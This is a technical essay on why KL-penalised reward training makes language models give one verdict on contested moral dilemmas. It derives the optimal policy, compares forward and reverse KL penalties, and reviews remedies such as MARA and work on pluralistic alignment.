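# Reverse KL, Reward Maximisation and the Loss of Moral Diversity in Language Models

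## How a language model spreads its answers to a moral question

A large language model writes text by drawing one small piece at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers when asked the same contested moral question many times. To turn the model into a usable assistant, developers train it further on human preferences or automatic scores, and after that training its answers often agree. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, or loss of diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces variety. With moral questions, it is also hard to say what has been lost when one position displaces the others, because people themselves disagree and no answer key exists.

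### From tokens to verdicts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is proportional to the probability of its token. Even if the longest piece belongs to a token with probability 0.45, the dart will land on a different piece 55% of the time.

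These local draws define a distribution over whole responses. The probability of a response is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Drawing the tokens in that order gives an exact sample from this distribution, even though the distribution is too large to write out. By Aboulalaâ's count, there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens.

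Much of the variety among samples is only in wording. For example, "Yes, tell her" and "I think she deserves to know" take the same position. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) therefore groups responses by the action they favour. An action's share is the total probability of all the responses that favour it. This total is infeasible to compute exactly, so the paper estimates it by sampling repeatedly and counting the responses that favour each action.

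In one of their dilemmas, roughly, your best friend at work has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's contributions and won't admit it to the boss. Do you tell the colleague? Suppose a base model, meaning one that has had its initial training on text but no training yet to follow instructions or please raters, answers Yes in 60% of samples and No in 40% (percentages invented for illustration). Yes and No are the verdicts, and 60/40 is the spread of answers.

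Entropy condenses a spread into one number:

H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6) − (0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

Entropy is 1 bit for an even split between Yes and No, 0.72 for an 80/20 split, 0.29 for 95/5, and 0 when the answers are unanimous. It changes little near an even split, and it doesn't depend on which answer leads, so a model that flipped from 60% Yes to 60% No would have the same entropy.

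Scherrer and colleagues put each ambiguous dilemma in six forms (three templates, two orders of the options) and drew ten responses per form. Sixty draws from a true 60/40 split have a standard error of about six percentage points, so on any single dilemma it is hard to tell 60/40 from 50/50. The split can also depend on wording. If one phrasing of a dilemma got Yes every time and another got Yes in only 20% of samples, the average would again be 60/40, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, but the average entropy within a phrasing would be just 0.36 bits. Most of the apparent indecision would then come from sensitivity to phrasing, so the researchers report consistency across forms separately from uncertainty within them.

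Refusals also make the spread of answers harder to measure. Scherrer and colleagues told the models not to refuse, excluded any refusals that still occurred, and entered a likelihood of 0.5 wherever a model gave no valid answer to a given form of the question. Under that rule, a model that always refused would look maximally undecided. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) counts refusals as a separate category. This seems safer for studying how training changes behaviour, because a rise in refusals is a different change from a rise in Yes answers. The paper also compares repeated sampling with reading the answer's probability directly from the model, and finds that the two methods agree closely when the format forces a short answer.

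The spread also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a single Yes-or-No token decides the verdict, a temperature of 0.6, the value Aboulalaâ reports for DeepSeek's web interface, changes a 60/40 split to about 66/34. A temperature close to zero changes it to almost 100/0 without any training. Showing that training narrowed the spread therefore requires samples taken at the same temperature before and after, preferably at 1, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged.

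### How post-training proceeds

The 60/40 split comes from pretraining. Developers adjust the model's parameters to make a very large body of text as probable as possible, which pushes the model towards the frequencies with which one phrase follows another in that text. If writers in the corpus take both sides of a question, the model should give both sides some probability. However, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as only somewhat aligned with the opinions in their pretraining data. How often an opinion appears in text can also differ from how common it is among people.

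A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Post-training refers to the steps that produce this second kind of behaviour.

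Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to a curated set of questions with good answers, so that the model learns to reply in that form. Because the objective is the same, SFT tends to reproduce the mix of verdicts in the example answers. If the examples all take one side, the model's range of verdicts can narrow slightly at this stage, before training with a reward begins.

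Next, raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every response a single number, r. The usual link between the choices and the numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

Developers choose the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between two rewards matters, because adding the same constant to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the Yes response, the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41; if 90 do, it is about 2.20. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the ordering of the rewards is enough to identify the good response among several. The next stage of training, however, also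 depends on the size of the gaps.

That stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now under the name of policy and written π, generates responses; the reward model scores them; and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is typically, as in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024), the model as SFT left it. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under no restraint will exploit its errors. The objective has an exact optimum, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties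 is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe as the reference model updated on the evidence of the reward.

Two later methods change parts of this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, addresses the same optimisation problem but trains directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert traces to the Tülu 3 project of autumn 2024, replaces the raters with a check on the answer, which typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. No such check is possible for the promotion dilemma, so if RLVR alters a model's moral verdicts, the effect presumably comes from training on other tasks, unless a developer substitutes some other judge for the check.

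### Two directions of mismatch

The KL in the objective stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It depends on which distribution does the averaging. Write p for a target distribution and π for the policy that training fits to it:

Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/π(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/p(y)]

Pretraining and SFT minimise a forward KL, which averages the mismatch over samples from the target, in this case the training text. The penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL, which averages the mismatch over the policy's own samples.

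If the target is the 60/40 split and the policy answers Yes 99% of the time, the forward KL is 1.70 bits and the reverse KL is 0.66 bits. If the policy stops answering No, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the reverse KL rises only to 0.74 bits. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, explains the difference by looking at individual terms of the sums. When the target gives an answer some probability and the policy gives it none, the forward term is unbounded, while the reverse term has a weight of zero and vanishes. The omission raises the reverse KL only indirectly, through the extra probability the policy gives to the answers it kept. Dropping a rare answer therefore adds little to the reverse KL, about 0.015 bits for a verdict that the target gives 1% of the time.

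The textbook illustration replaces the two verdicts with a continuous line from a firm No at −3 to a firm Yes at +3. The target has a peak at each of these points, with 40% of the mass around No and 60% around Yes, and each peak has a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve fits this target poorly under either direction of KL, but in different ways. The forward fit must match the target's mean and variance, so it centres on 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 3.1 and spans both peaks. About a quarter of its samples fall within one unit of the midpoint, a noncommittal region that holds only about 2% of the target's mass. The reverse fit sits almost exactly on the Yes peak and leaves out the No peak, although it could settle on the No peak instead if the optimisation started near −3. For this reason, forward KL is usually called mass covering and reverse KL mode seeking.

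Both failures occur because a single bell curve cannot fit two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues compared the two directions using a Gaussian curve and then a flexible distribution that could take any shape, and in the flexible case both directions recovered both peaks. Either divergence is zero when the policy matches the target exactly and positive otherwise, so if the model can represent the target, both have the same minimum. *TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a small forward KL divergence keeps every answer close to its target share. The inequality also holds for reverse KL, so a divergence of 0.01 bits in either direction keeps each share within about six percentage points of its target.

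The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model fits the target imperfectly, and how closely real language models fit it is an open question. A model can easily represent a 60/40 choice between two tokens, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a distribution over whole responses is harder. Concentrating on one response only requires making one token probable at each position, whereas spreading probability over all the acceptable responses in the right proportions requires the model to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the texts branch. An optimiser that falls short of the target may therefore reach a narrow policy more easily than a broad one, and reverse KL penalises a narrow policy comparatively lightly.

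### What a spread might be for

Entropy measures how varied the verdicts are and leaves open whether they vary in the right way. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, offer two standards that bear on the example. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

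P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

with M for the model, H for the human reference and g for the group or context it comes from, and adds that the human side is itself an estimate. If 60% of the chosen population would tell the colleague, the example model passes. If 90% would, it fails, even though its answers are more varied than theirs.

Overton pluralism applies to a single response, which should set out the whole range of reasonable positions. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model that always lays out the case for telling and the case for keeping quiet meets this standard even if its verdict never varies. Training could therefore destroy distributional pluralism while preserving or even strengthening Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues argue that standard alignment may reduce distributional pluralism, but allow that preference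 training may encourage Overton pluralism to the extent that users like such replies.

Both standards have drawbacks. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions as often as its members hold them, and for a general assistant it is unclear which population to match. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which positions are reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance.

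In the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, most of the 28 models were highly uncertain on the ambiguous dilemmas. A group that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 was more certain, with an average entropy of about 0.7, close to an 80/20 split. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences had made most of the models in this group more certain. But the survey could not isolate a cause, because the models differed in size, data and maker, and all of them had already been through some fine-tuning. The training objective, the raters, the example answers or the way developers sample could each narrow the spread.

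It is also unclear whether the base model's 60/40 split was ever moral uncertainty, the term philosophers use for an agent's divided credence over which moral claims or theories are true. As Aboulalaâ insists, a token probability is an estimated frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition. The split may only reflect how often people write Yes or No.

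## What reward training with a KL penalty aims at, and when that target is narrow

The training objective is the easiest to study alone among the possible causes of narrowing, because a few lines of algebra give its optimum exactly. If the optimal policy would answer No 99% of the time, a better optimiser or a longer run won't bring back the missing Yes answers. If the optimal policy would still split 60/40 but the trained model is much narrower, the fitting went wrong.

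### Deriving the target

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written out as sums, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Both sums average over the policy's own samples, so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a reverse KL, except that the denominators don't add up to one. Call their total Z. Dividing by Z turns them into a proper distribution:

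π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* into the sum leaves log Z over as a constant:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the rewards, the reference model and β, but not on the policy, so J is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only at π*. Korbak and colleagues prove this in an appendix, and later papers such as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restate it. GX-Chen and colleagues add that the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of KL(π‖π*), so training moves the policy towards π* from the first step.

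The penalty uses the reverse KL between the policy and the reference model, while the derived expression uses the reverse KL between the policy and π*. At the optimum, the KL to π* is zero, but the KL to the reference model is usually still positive.

Setting β to zero leaves only the expected reward to maximise. If one response scores highest, the optimal policy produces that response every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent this, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If several responses tie for the highest score, any split among them is equally good, so a 60/40 policy and an always-Yes policy get the same value. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls this a degeneracy, which even a very small KL penalty removes.

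### The reward as evidence

Z cancels when two responses are compared under π*:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

This is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, and Korbak and colleagues base their interpretation on it. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. β sets the strength of the evidence, so halving β squares the factor by which a given reward gap multiplies the odds. Training the policy is then variational inference, which means approximating a posterior with the closest distribution that a particular kind of model can represent.

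The word "evidence" can mislead when applied to moral verdicts. The update changes a distribution over responses, assuming that the response is good by the standard of the reward. A posterior of 99% No would show which answer the reward model scores higher, not 99% confidence that telling the colleague is wrong. The developer also sets the strength of this evidence by choosing β, whereas nobody chooses the strength of ordinary evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't explain why an earlier experiment found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL from the starting model.

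The reading is still useful because it separates the choice of a target from the attempt to reach it, and either can go wrong without the other.

### What happens to 60/40

If Yes and No earn the same reward, the second term in the ratio formula is zero, so the target stays at 60/40 for any β above zero.

Now suppose No earns 0.5 more reward than Yes. A reward model would learn this gap from raters who preferred No about 62% of the time. At β = 1, the gap multiplies the weight of No by exp(0.5), or 1.65, which makes the weights 0.60 for Yes and 0.66 for No. No then gets about 52% of the probability. With the same raters, reward model and reference model, lowering β to 0.1 raises the multiplier to exp(5), or 148. The weights become 0.60 for Yes and 59.4 for No, so No gets about 99%.

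The target gives the two verdicts equal probability when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log reference probability, here at β ≈ 1.23. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%; the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and in the optimised policies the more likely answer did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

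The calculation for the dilemma treats each verdict as one response, but a reward model scores whole responses, and many of them share a verdict. A verdict's share under π* is proportional to its reference share times the average of exp(r/β) over its responses. At small β, the few best-scoring responses dominate that average, so a reward that treats two moral positions equally on average can still nearly eliminate one of them. Suppose every Yes response earns 0, while half the No responses earn 0.5 and the other half earn −0.5. Both verdicts have the same average reward, but at β = 0.1 No has 98% of the probability under π*, nearly all of it on the responses that earn 0.5.

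### How small β usually is

GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 a commonly used value. At that setting, if two responses have equal reference probability and their rewards differ by just 0.1, the target makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely, so in practice the target has only one answer. This is the main reason they claim that correctly optimising the objective produces collapse.

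β means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, also rescales rewards. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group that splits 60/40 between two verdicts, a raw reward gap of either 0.5 or 0.05 becomes a gap of about 2. A small raw gap between the verdicts therefore doesn't prevent a narrow target, unless other differences among the responses make the rewards vary much more than the gap does.

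*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reward is finite and the reference model gives every action some probability, the optimum does too. It concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the conclusion holds only if collapse means that an action's probability falls to exactly zero. In the dilemma, with a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.01, the target gives Yes a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²², so nobody sampling the model would ever see it.

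*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one answer to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This fits the formula, in which the reference model's influence stays fixed while the reward's influence grows as 1/β. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's own probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes get shares proportional to their rewards. This is a problem for moral verdicts scored by a preference-trained reward model, because the shares depend on the absolute size of the rewards and the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the difference between them. Rewards of 1.0 and 1.5 would give a 40/60 split, whereas rewards of 10.0 and 10.5 would give about 49/51, even though the two pairs are equivalent under Bradley–Terry.

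A lopsided reference model can also make the target narrow when rewards are equal. If the reference model answers Yes 95% of the time and both verdicts earn the same reward, the target is 95/5 at any value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a failure because their informal standard for a diverse target is that every high-reward answer should have a high probability. The failure matters in mathematics, where a checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1 and the unusual solutions may be the interesting ones. Someone who wants to preserve the base model's spread of moral answers would find the same result reassuring. According to the abstract of the published version, equal verifiable rewards tend to specify concentrated targets, but this is true only if the reference model was already concentrated among the correct answers.

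Some developers add an entropy bonus with weight η. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum, which is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η)). The bonus both flattens the reference model's distribution and weakens the effect of the reward. With β and η both at 0.1, No's share in the dilemma falls from 99% to 91%. The target returns to the original as η approaches zero, but the reward gap has an exponential effect at any setting.

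### A forward-KL penalty

Because forward KL punishes omissions, an obvious remedy is to turn the penalty round and maximise E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum then has a different form:

π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number slightly or greatly above the highest reward, whichever makes the probabilities sum to one. In the dilemma, with No earning 0.5 more than Yes, the two penalties give these targets:

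| β | Share of Yes, reverse-KL penalty | Share of Yes, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0.0012 |

At small β, the minority answer keeps a far larger share under the forward penalty, because its share falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. That share still falls to about one answer in 800 at β = 0.001, so GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty doesn't guarantee coverage. With equal rewards, both penalties leave the reference shares unchanged.

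*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same optimum and shows how to convert between the two penalties. Any target under the forward penalty is also the target under the reverse penalty for a suitably transformed reward, so the choice of penalty can be seen as partly a choice about how to score answers. In the dilemma at β = 0.1, switching to the forward penalty gives the same target as keeping the reverse penalty and cutting the reward gap from 0.5 to about 0.25.

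GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that following the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. The mass-covering intuition applies to minimising KL(p‖π) for a target p, which for π* would mean supervised training on samples from π*, and not to adding KL(π_ref‖π) as a penalty to a reward objective. They cite work suggesting that GRPO implementations may have accidentally estimated a forward KL when they were meant to penalise the reverse KL, so a paper's description of its penalty may not match what the code computed.

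### Changing the reward to widen the target

The formula for π* can also be solved for the reward. For any distribution p that gives probability only where the reference model does, a reward of β log [p(y)/π_ref(y)] makes p the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this kind to recover a two-peaked Gaussian mixture exactly. In the dilemma, moving the model from 60/40 to 50/50 at β = 0.1 requires a reward for No that is 0.041 higher than the reward for Yes. Reward training with a reverse-KL penalty can therefore aim at a broad distribution if someone sets the rewards to produce it.

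GX-Chen and colleagues turned this observation into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer picks a threshold τ for a good response. In each batch of samples, the algorithm finds the good response z that the reference model considers most likely, and uses it as an anchor. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every good response y gets a new one:

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

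Good responses that have low probability under the reference model receive a larger bonus. When r̄ replaces r in the formula for π*, the factor π_ref(y) cancels, so every good response has the same weight as the anchor.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, and either number earned a reward of 1. Under ordinary training, across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number, in most cases 1, which the base model already output more often. In many runs with MARA, the model produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

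The target alone doesn't explain this result. The rewards were equal, so by the ratio formula the optimum keeps the base model's proportions of 1s and 2s. If the base model gave 2 any appreciable share, a run that ended on 1 every time became narrower than its target, and a run that ended on 2 went against the target's proportions. MARA helped in this experiment, but part of what it corrected was probably a failure to fit the target.

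The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with a reward model and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. On a count of functionally distinct answers, the base model scored 4.01, GRPO 3.96 and RLOO 3.88. MARA scored 4.14 with a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. On a second reward model, not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO. Only the forward version's gain in distinct answers looks larger than the noise. A measure based on the meaning of the answers didn't improve. The base model scored 0.220, GRPO 0.193 and RLOO 0.192, while MARA scored 0.186 with the reverse penalty and 0.193 with the forward one.

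In a third test, on models that design drug molecules, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% across four settings, and the increase was significant in two. The number of structurally distinct clusters fell from 67 to 59 in one setting and stayed about the same in the other three. Together, the tests support MARA as a low-overhead improvement, and the evidence is clearest where the acceptable answers are few and known in advance.

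MARA has a further limitation for moral questions. It makes good responses equally likely rather than preserving the reference model's shares. If the reference model splits 90/10 between two acceptable verdicts and each verdict counts as one response, the target becomes 50/50. In practice, MARA works on whole responses, so a verdict that the model can express in a larger number of acceptable ways gets more of the probability. Someone also has to set the threshold for a good response, and if only one side of a dilemma passes, that side gets all the probability. Methods that start from an explicit target for the verdicts avoid some of these problems.

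### When the model cannot reach the target

So far we have assumed that the policy can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines what happens when it can't, using rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As β shrinks, the target approaches what the paper calls the filtered model, which is the base model with the invalid outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. This target is broad. If a judge accepted either verdict on the dilemma whenever it came with competent reasons, and the same share of answers on each side had such reasons, the filtered model would still split 60/40.

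Developers can't simply aim at the filtered model with reverse KL. It gives invalid outputs zero probability, whereas an ordinary language model gives every output at least a little, and a single such output makes the reverse KL infinite. They have to use a small positive β, and there the ranking of imperfect policies becomes a problem. For two candidate policies π and π′ with validity rates μ and μ′,

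J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)]

At small β, a slight advantage in validity outweighs a large loss of coverage. The paper gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model, meaning that 7% of its probability would have to move for the two to match. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and its distance is 0.54. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

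The same arithmetic applies to the dilemma. Suppose that a judge accepts both verdicts, but that a model giving both produces unacceptable replies slightly more often than one that always answers Yes. Always answering Yes adds a penalty of about 0.51β. At β = 0.001, one additional bad reply in 2,000 is enough for the always-Yes policy to score higher, even though the target is still 60/40.

The same paper shows the full process in a toy model whose outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy can use only the previous token when choosing the next, so it chooses the last token without access to the first, and no policy of this kind can match the filtered model. With only 27 sequences, the objective and its gradient can be computed exactly, without sampling noise. At β = 0.2, the best policy the optimiser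 found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of those sequences. For very small β, the entropy fell to about 0.04 nats, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model (a nat is 1.44 bits).

The restriction on the policy does not fully explain the collapse, because some policies in the same restricted family come within a total variation distance of about 0.37 of the filtered model, while the collapsed policy settled near 0.67. Minimising forward KL to the filtered model produced a much more varied policy, but its answers were valid only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. Whether large language models face such a severe trade-off between variety and validity is unknown, and the paper presents its prediction of collapse as qualitative, without a formal guarantee.

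The paper then removed the restriction, so that the family contained the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β, because the steep early gains in validity carried the policy into a narrow region before it came near the target. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Training can therefore miss a target that the model is able to represent, and the order in which a developer uses different values of β may matter.

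### Measuring both directions in a trained model

Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of omission in a full-sized language model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, until its accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked. Then they resumed training from the best checkpoint with a reverse-KL penalty towards it, with β set to 0.001 (the value DeepSeek-R1 used), 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. After 100 more steps, they measured the forward and reverse KL between the new policy and the checkpoint.

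Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately large. Penalties of 0.1 or less only delayed the decline in held-out accuracy, while a penalty of 1.0 prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had settled on a few shortcut solutions and dropped others that the checkpoint produced. Dropping solutions in this way adds little to the reverse KL.

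A large forward KL beside a smaller reverse KL does not establish mode seeking, because a policy that perfectly fits a narrow target produces the same pattern. In the dilemma at β = 0.1 with a gap of 0.5, the reverse KL between π* and the reference model is 0.86 nats and the forward KL is 2.09. How the two change with β is more informative. If the policy tracked π* exactly, raising β to 1 would bring both down to about 0.03 nats, with the forward KL falling by the larger factor. Huang and colleagues observed the forward KL falling more slowly, which suggests that their policies were not close to π*. But 100 steps may be too few to approach the optimum, particularly at the smallest β, so the mismatch could reflect unfinished training as much as the direction of the divergence. The reference was also a checkpoint that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the measurements exclude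 any variety the base model had lost by then.

Their remedy adds one correct response from the checkpoint to each group of training samples and trains the policy on the mixture. Combined with a matching change to the objective, it raised average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 37.1% to 43.0%. With Qwen3-8B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 37.0% to 48.1%. Without the added responses, training eventually collapsed again. This supports the idea that the policy was losing solutions it needed, but it doesn't show that reverse KL was the cause, because the added responses also change the training data.

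### Which part belongs to the target

The two sources of collapse need different remedies, and the ratio formula shows how much each source could contribute. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the target alone takes Yes from 60% to 1%. Fitting the same target with another divergence would recover none of that loss, because mode seeking can remove only the last percentage point. With equal rewards, the target remains 60/40, and any loss beyond sampling noise comes from the fitting. The direction of the divergence, the limits of the model and the path the optimiser took all contribute to that loss.

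A researcher could sample the reference model many times on one dilemma, weight each response by exp(r/β), and add up the weights for each verdict. Each verdict's share of the total weight estimates its share under π*. If the trained policy matches these shares, the developer needs different rewards or a larger β. If the policy is narrower, a different divergence or a gentler schedule for β might help. The estimate works well at β = 1, but at β = 0.001 one or two high-scoring samples account for almost all the weight, so it becomes unreliable at the settings where collapse is most likely.

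Raters rarely divide evenly on a moral question, so a learned reward will usually favour one verdict. At the small values of β that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, even a slight difference in reward makes the target put nearly all its probability on that verdict. When a model trained on such rewards stops giving the minority answer, the target is therefore the first cause to check, although mode seeking may well have sped up the loss.

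## How a divided set of raters becomes a near-certain verdict

The reward gap between two moral verdicts often begins as a disagreement among raters. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the Yes answer to the promotion dilemma, the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, which accurately reflects a nearly even division. The verdict becomes nearly certain afterwards, when the KL-penalised objective divides the gap by β.

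### From the raters' odds to the model's odds

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine the two steps in one formula. Let p be the share of raters who prefer response y to its only rival, y′. The Bradley–Terry fit chooses rewards for which

p / (1 − p) = exp(r(y)) / exp(r(y′))

so exp(r(y)) is proportional to p, and exp(r(y′)) to 1 − p. Substituting these into the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty gives

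π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

and the same expression for y′ with 1 − p in place of p. The model's odds are therefore the reference model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. DPO has the same optimum, so the result covers both methods.

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means an exponent between 10 and 100. If the reference model is evenly split and 80% of raters prefer y, then at β = 0.1 the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The optimal policy produces y 99.9999% of the time.

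A closer division among the raters gives a less extreme result. In the dilemma, the base model's odds for Yes are 60/40, or 1.5. If 55% of raters prefer Yes, their odds are 1.22. At β = 0.1 the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, which gives 7.44, so the target odds are 1.5 × 7.44 = 11.2, or about 92% Yes. At β = 1 the target odds are 1.5 × 1.22 = 1.83, or about 65% Yes. No value of β gives the raters' 55%, because any majority for Yes among them raises the share above the base model's 60%.

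The target is also very sensitive to who the raters were. If 45% of raters had preferred Yes instead of 55%, the target at β = 0.1 would have been 17% Yes. With 100 raters, the standard error is about five percentage points, so chance differences in who was recruited could determine which verdict the trained model nearly always gives.

With more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues replace p with the share of people who like an answer best, if preferences fit an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options. In their hypothetical survey on reducing income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives each answer equal probability and β = 0.1, the trained model chooses the minimum wage 99.996% of the time and education and training about once in 25,000 answers.

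All of this assumes that the reward model recovers p. If each pair of responses gets only one label, the reward model has to infer how divided the raters are from similar pairs. And if the developer keeps only the majority's label for each pair, the reward model is trained as if a 55% majority were unanimous.

### The reference model's share in the result

At β = 1 the raters' odds pass through unamplified, yet the target in the dilemma is 65% Yes when 55% of the raters chose Yes. The extra ten points come from the base model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this an algorithmic bias, meaning that it comes from the objective and would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. They hold the policy to a standard they call preference matching:

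π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum runs over all responses to the prompt. Training with a KL penalty meets this standard if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over the responses, which no real language model is.

The reference model can also work against the majority. If it answered Yes only 1% of the time and 55% of raters preferred Yes, the target would be 1.2% Yes at β = 1 and still only 7% at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model almost never gives an answer that some raters prefer. This can happen when a small β exaggerates a majority among the raters, or at any β when the reference model is lopsided.

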